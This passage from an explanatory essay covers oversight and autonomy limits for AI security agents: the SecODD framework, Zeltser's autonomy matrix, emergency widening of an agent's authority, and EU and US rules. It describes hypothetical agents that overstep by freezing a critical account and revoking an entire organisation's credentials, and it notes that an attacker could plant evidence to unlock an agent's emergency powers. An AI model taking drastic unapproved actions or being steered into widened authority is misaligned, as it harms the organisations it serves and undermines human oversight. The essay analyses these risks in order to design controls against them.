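The researchers' choice of control state is also doubtful. They class the whole response as reversible, even though it includes freezing the account behind a critical program, which is their own example of a high-impact action. Under the stricter class, two people must approve any action that affects accounts or customer services. Unless two people had approved the freeze, the agent would have failed the check on human oversight as well. A response with several steps should take the class of its most serious step. Otherwise, a company could avoid the stricter approval rule by combining a drastic action with mild ones.

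In the other incident, maintenance leaves a clock slightly wrong. One-time login codes depend on accurate clocks, so many employees' codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack using stolen passwords and revokes the whole organisation's credentials. Kang and colleagues would take that power away from the agent and have it slow login attempts, ask for an additional check, or block only the suspicious sources. These responses would have worked tolerably well whether the cause was an attack or the clock.

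This shows how an auditor might use the framework, but not whether it reduces harm. The researchers acknowledge that the passes and failures follow from their assumptions about each incident, and they have no data from working security teams. Some thresholds could also be misleading. An organisation passes the evidence check with 95 per cent of the required records, even if the missing 5 per cent include the approval for the migration.

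### One kind of action at a time

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser has proposed a simpler way to record an agent's authority, which he summarises for the training company SANS. His Security Autonomy Matrix is a table with one row for each security task in which an AI's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. For each task, people decide separately how freely the agent may read, write, send, spend and delete.

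AI autonomy has five levels, from lowest to highest: a person does everything, the AI only recommends, the AI acts after a person approves each action, the AI acts alone within set limits, and the AI acts alone with checks afterwards. An agent that removes fraudulent emails might read mailboxes freely but need approval for every deletion. Zeltser points out that the agent could instead move messages to a quarantine, from which an administrator can restore them. It could then handle routine removals alone.

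The matrix separates actions that Kang and colleagues group together in the migration example. Isolating the server and disabling an account count as writes, because staff can restore the earlier state. Ending users' sessions is closer to a delete if people lose unsaved work. A company using the matrix would therefore have had to ask whether the agent needed to end the sessions.

The kind of action is only a rough guide to harm. Isolating a spare laptop and isolating the server behind a hospital's drug cabinets are both write actions, but the second could do far more harm. Zeltser asks people to weigh how much a mistake would affect against how quickly it could be reversed, which leaves much to their judgement. SecODD requires an explicit list of assets, which takes far more work to maintain.

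Zeltser also gives every grant of authority an expiry date. An agent can earn more freedom through a good record and lose it through errors, such as wrongly removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change to the underlying model reopens the decision, since the agent earned its freedom with the previous version. SecODD suspends authority after failures but has no comparable expiry date. No trial has tested either approach, so the main argument for the matrix is that it is easy to adopt. A team can start with two or three rows describing what its agents can already do.

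### When a crisis doesn't fit the limits

The hardest objection to all these limits is that people have to write them before they know what the next crisis will be. The designers of Spain's load shedding planned for a power shortage, but the problem turned out to be excess voltage. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, similarly say that fixed monitoring rules work poorly as workloads and attacks change, and that most existing controls assume AI systems that run briefly, do a narrow job or have a person supervising them.

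Limits on reach, duration and reversibility are safer to write in advance than rules tied to a particular threat. A rule that lets a system isolate at most five servers, for at most half an hour, restricts the damage from a needless isolation whatever caused the alarm. But a rule that depends on recognising ransomware works only if the next crisis looks like the ransomware its author had in mind. For much the same reason, nuclear operators protect safety functions without first identifying the accident.

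Even a good limit on reach can stop an agent from doing enough. The Irish health service eventually disconnected its whole network, and Colonial closed its whole pipeline. An agent limited to five servers couldn't have done either.

Kang and colleagues address this problem with a rule that temporarily widens the agent's authority, based on the severity of the incident and how recently a person or system verified the state of the software involved. In their example, a severe sign of ransomware and a recent verification could together allow the agent to isolate a live system it normally may not touch.

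A wrong diagnosis can widen the agent's authority. In the migration example, the mass renaming of files looks like a severe sign of ransomware, and the recent verification might be accurate, since nobody has tampered with the software. If both conditions hold, the agent gains permission to isolate the live server because it has mistaken a migration for an attack, and that same mistake makes isolation harmful. The audit would then treat the action as authorised, because it accepts any action that fits either the normal domain or the widened one.

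An attacker who planted evidence of a severe attack could unlock the same emergency powers on purpose.

Organisations can make it safer to widen an agent's authority. They can first require evidence that played no part in the original diagnosis, such as confirmation from the person in charge of planned changes. They can also limit the extra authority to reversible actions and have it expire within minutes. For anything as large as a full shutdown, they can keep two people on call with the power to order it. Each safeguard takes time and may be too slow for the fastest attacks. But a hospital can measure how long its two people take to answer and weigh that delay against the harm a needless shutdown of every ward would cause.

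### What the law requires

Stock markets have some of the most specific rules. European Union standards from 2017 require a trading firm to have a "kill function" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also check orders before they reach the market, with limits on their price, value and volume, and on the number of messages. After an algorithm has executed a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

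In the United States, the SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule doesn't expressly require a kill function. Knight Capital was the first company the SEC penalised under the rule, and it paid $12 million.

A kill function cancels orders that haven't gone through, but it can't reverse completed trades. A firm that has bought shares and was about to sell futures to offset the risk may be more exposed after the stop than before.

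The EU's AI Act sets a broader duty of human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Unlike SecODD, it does not require an override to work within a specified time.

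These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including some in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

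Even then, Article 14 may not cover many of the agents that defend networks. In critical infrastructure, the Act's high-risk category is for "safety components", and recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The European Commission excludes, for example, an AI system that monitors the cybersecurity of energy networks, but includes one that looks for anomalies in a power grid's operation to support decisions about shutdowns. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the same division between safety and cybersecurity.

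An agent that can disconnect equipment doesn't fit this division well. Its purpose may be cybersecurity, but if it wrongly cuts off a grid operator's control computers, people could lose power. The 2026 amendments define a safety component partly as one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. That wording could cover such an agent, although the recital suggests otherwise. The duties don't apply yet, so no court has had to decide.

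The main international advice on AI in industrial control systems is voluntary. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven other bodies, and the NSA (2025) announced it on 3 December 2025. The agencies advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Where AI changes the instructions that control equipment, they want operators to add points at which a person can intervene, because problems can escalate before anyone notices.

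The agencies also advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems, and to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. These measures work only if staff can still run the plant without the AI, so CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that staff keep up their manual skills. They also ask operators to include AI failures and attacks on AI systems in their incident response plans.

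The US National Institute of Standards and Technology updated its general guidance on incident response in April 2025. The guidance, which is voluntary for most organisations, allows both automatic and manual containment. It also recommends that organisations declare the end of recovery according to set criteria and complete their record of the incident, which makes the hand-back a step that somebody has to carry out.
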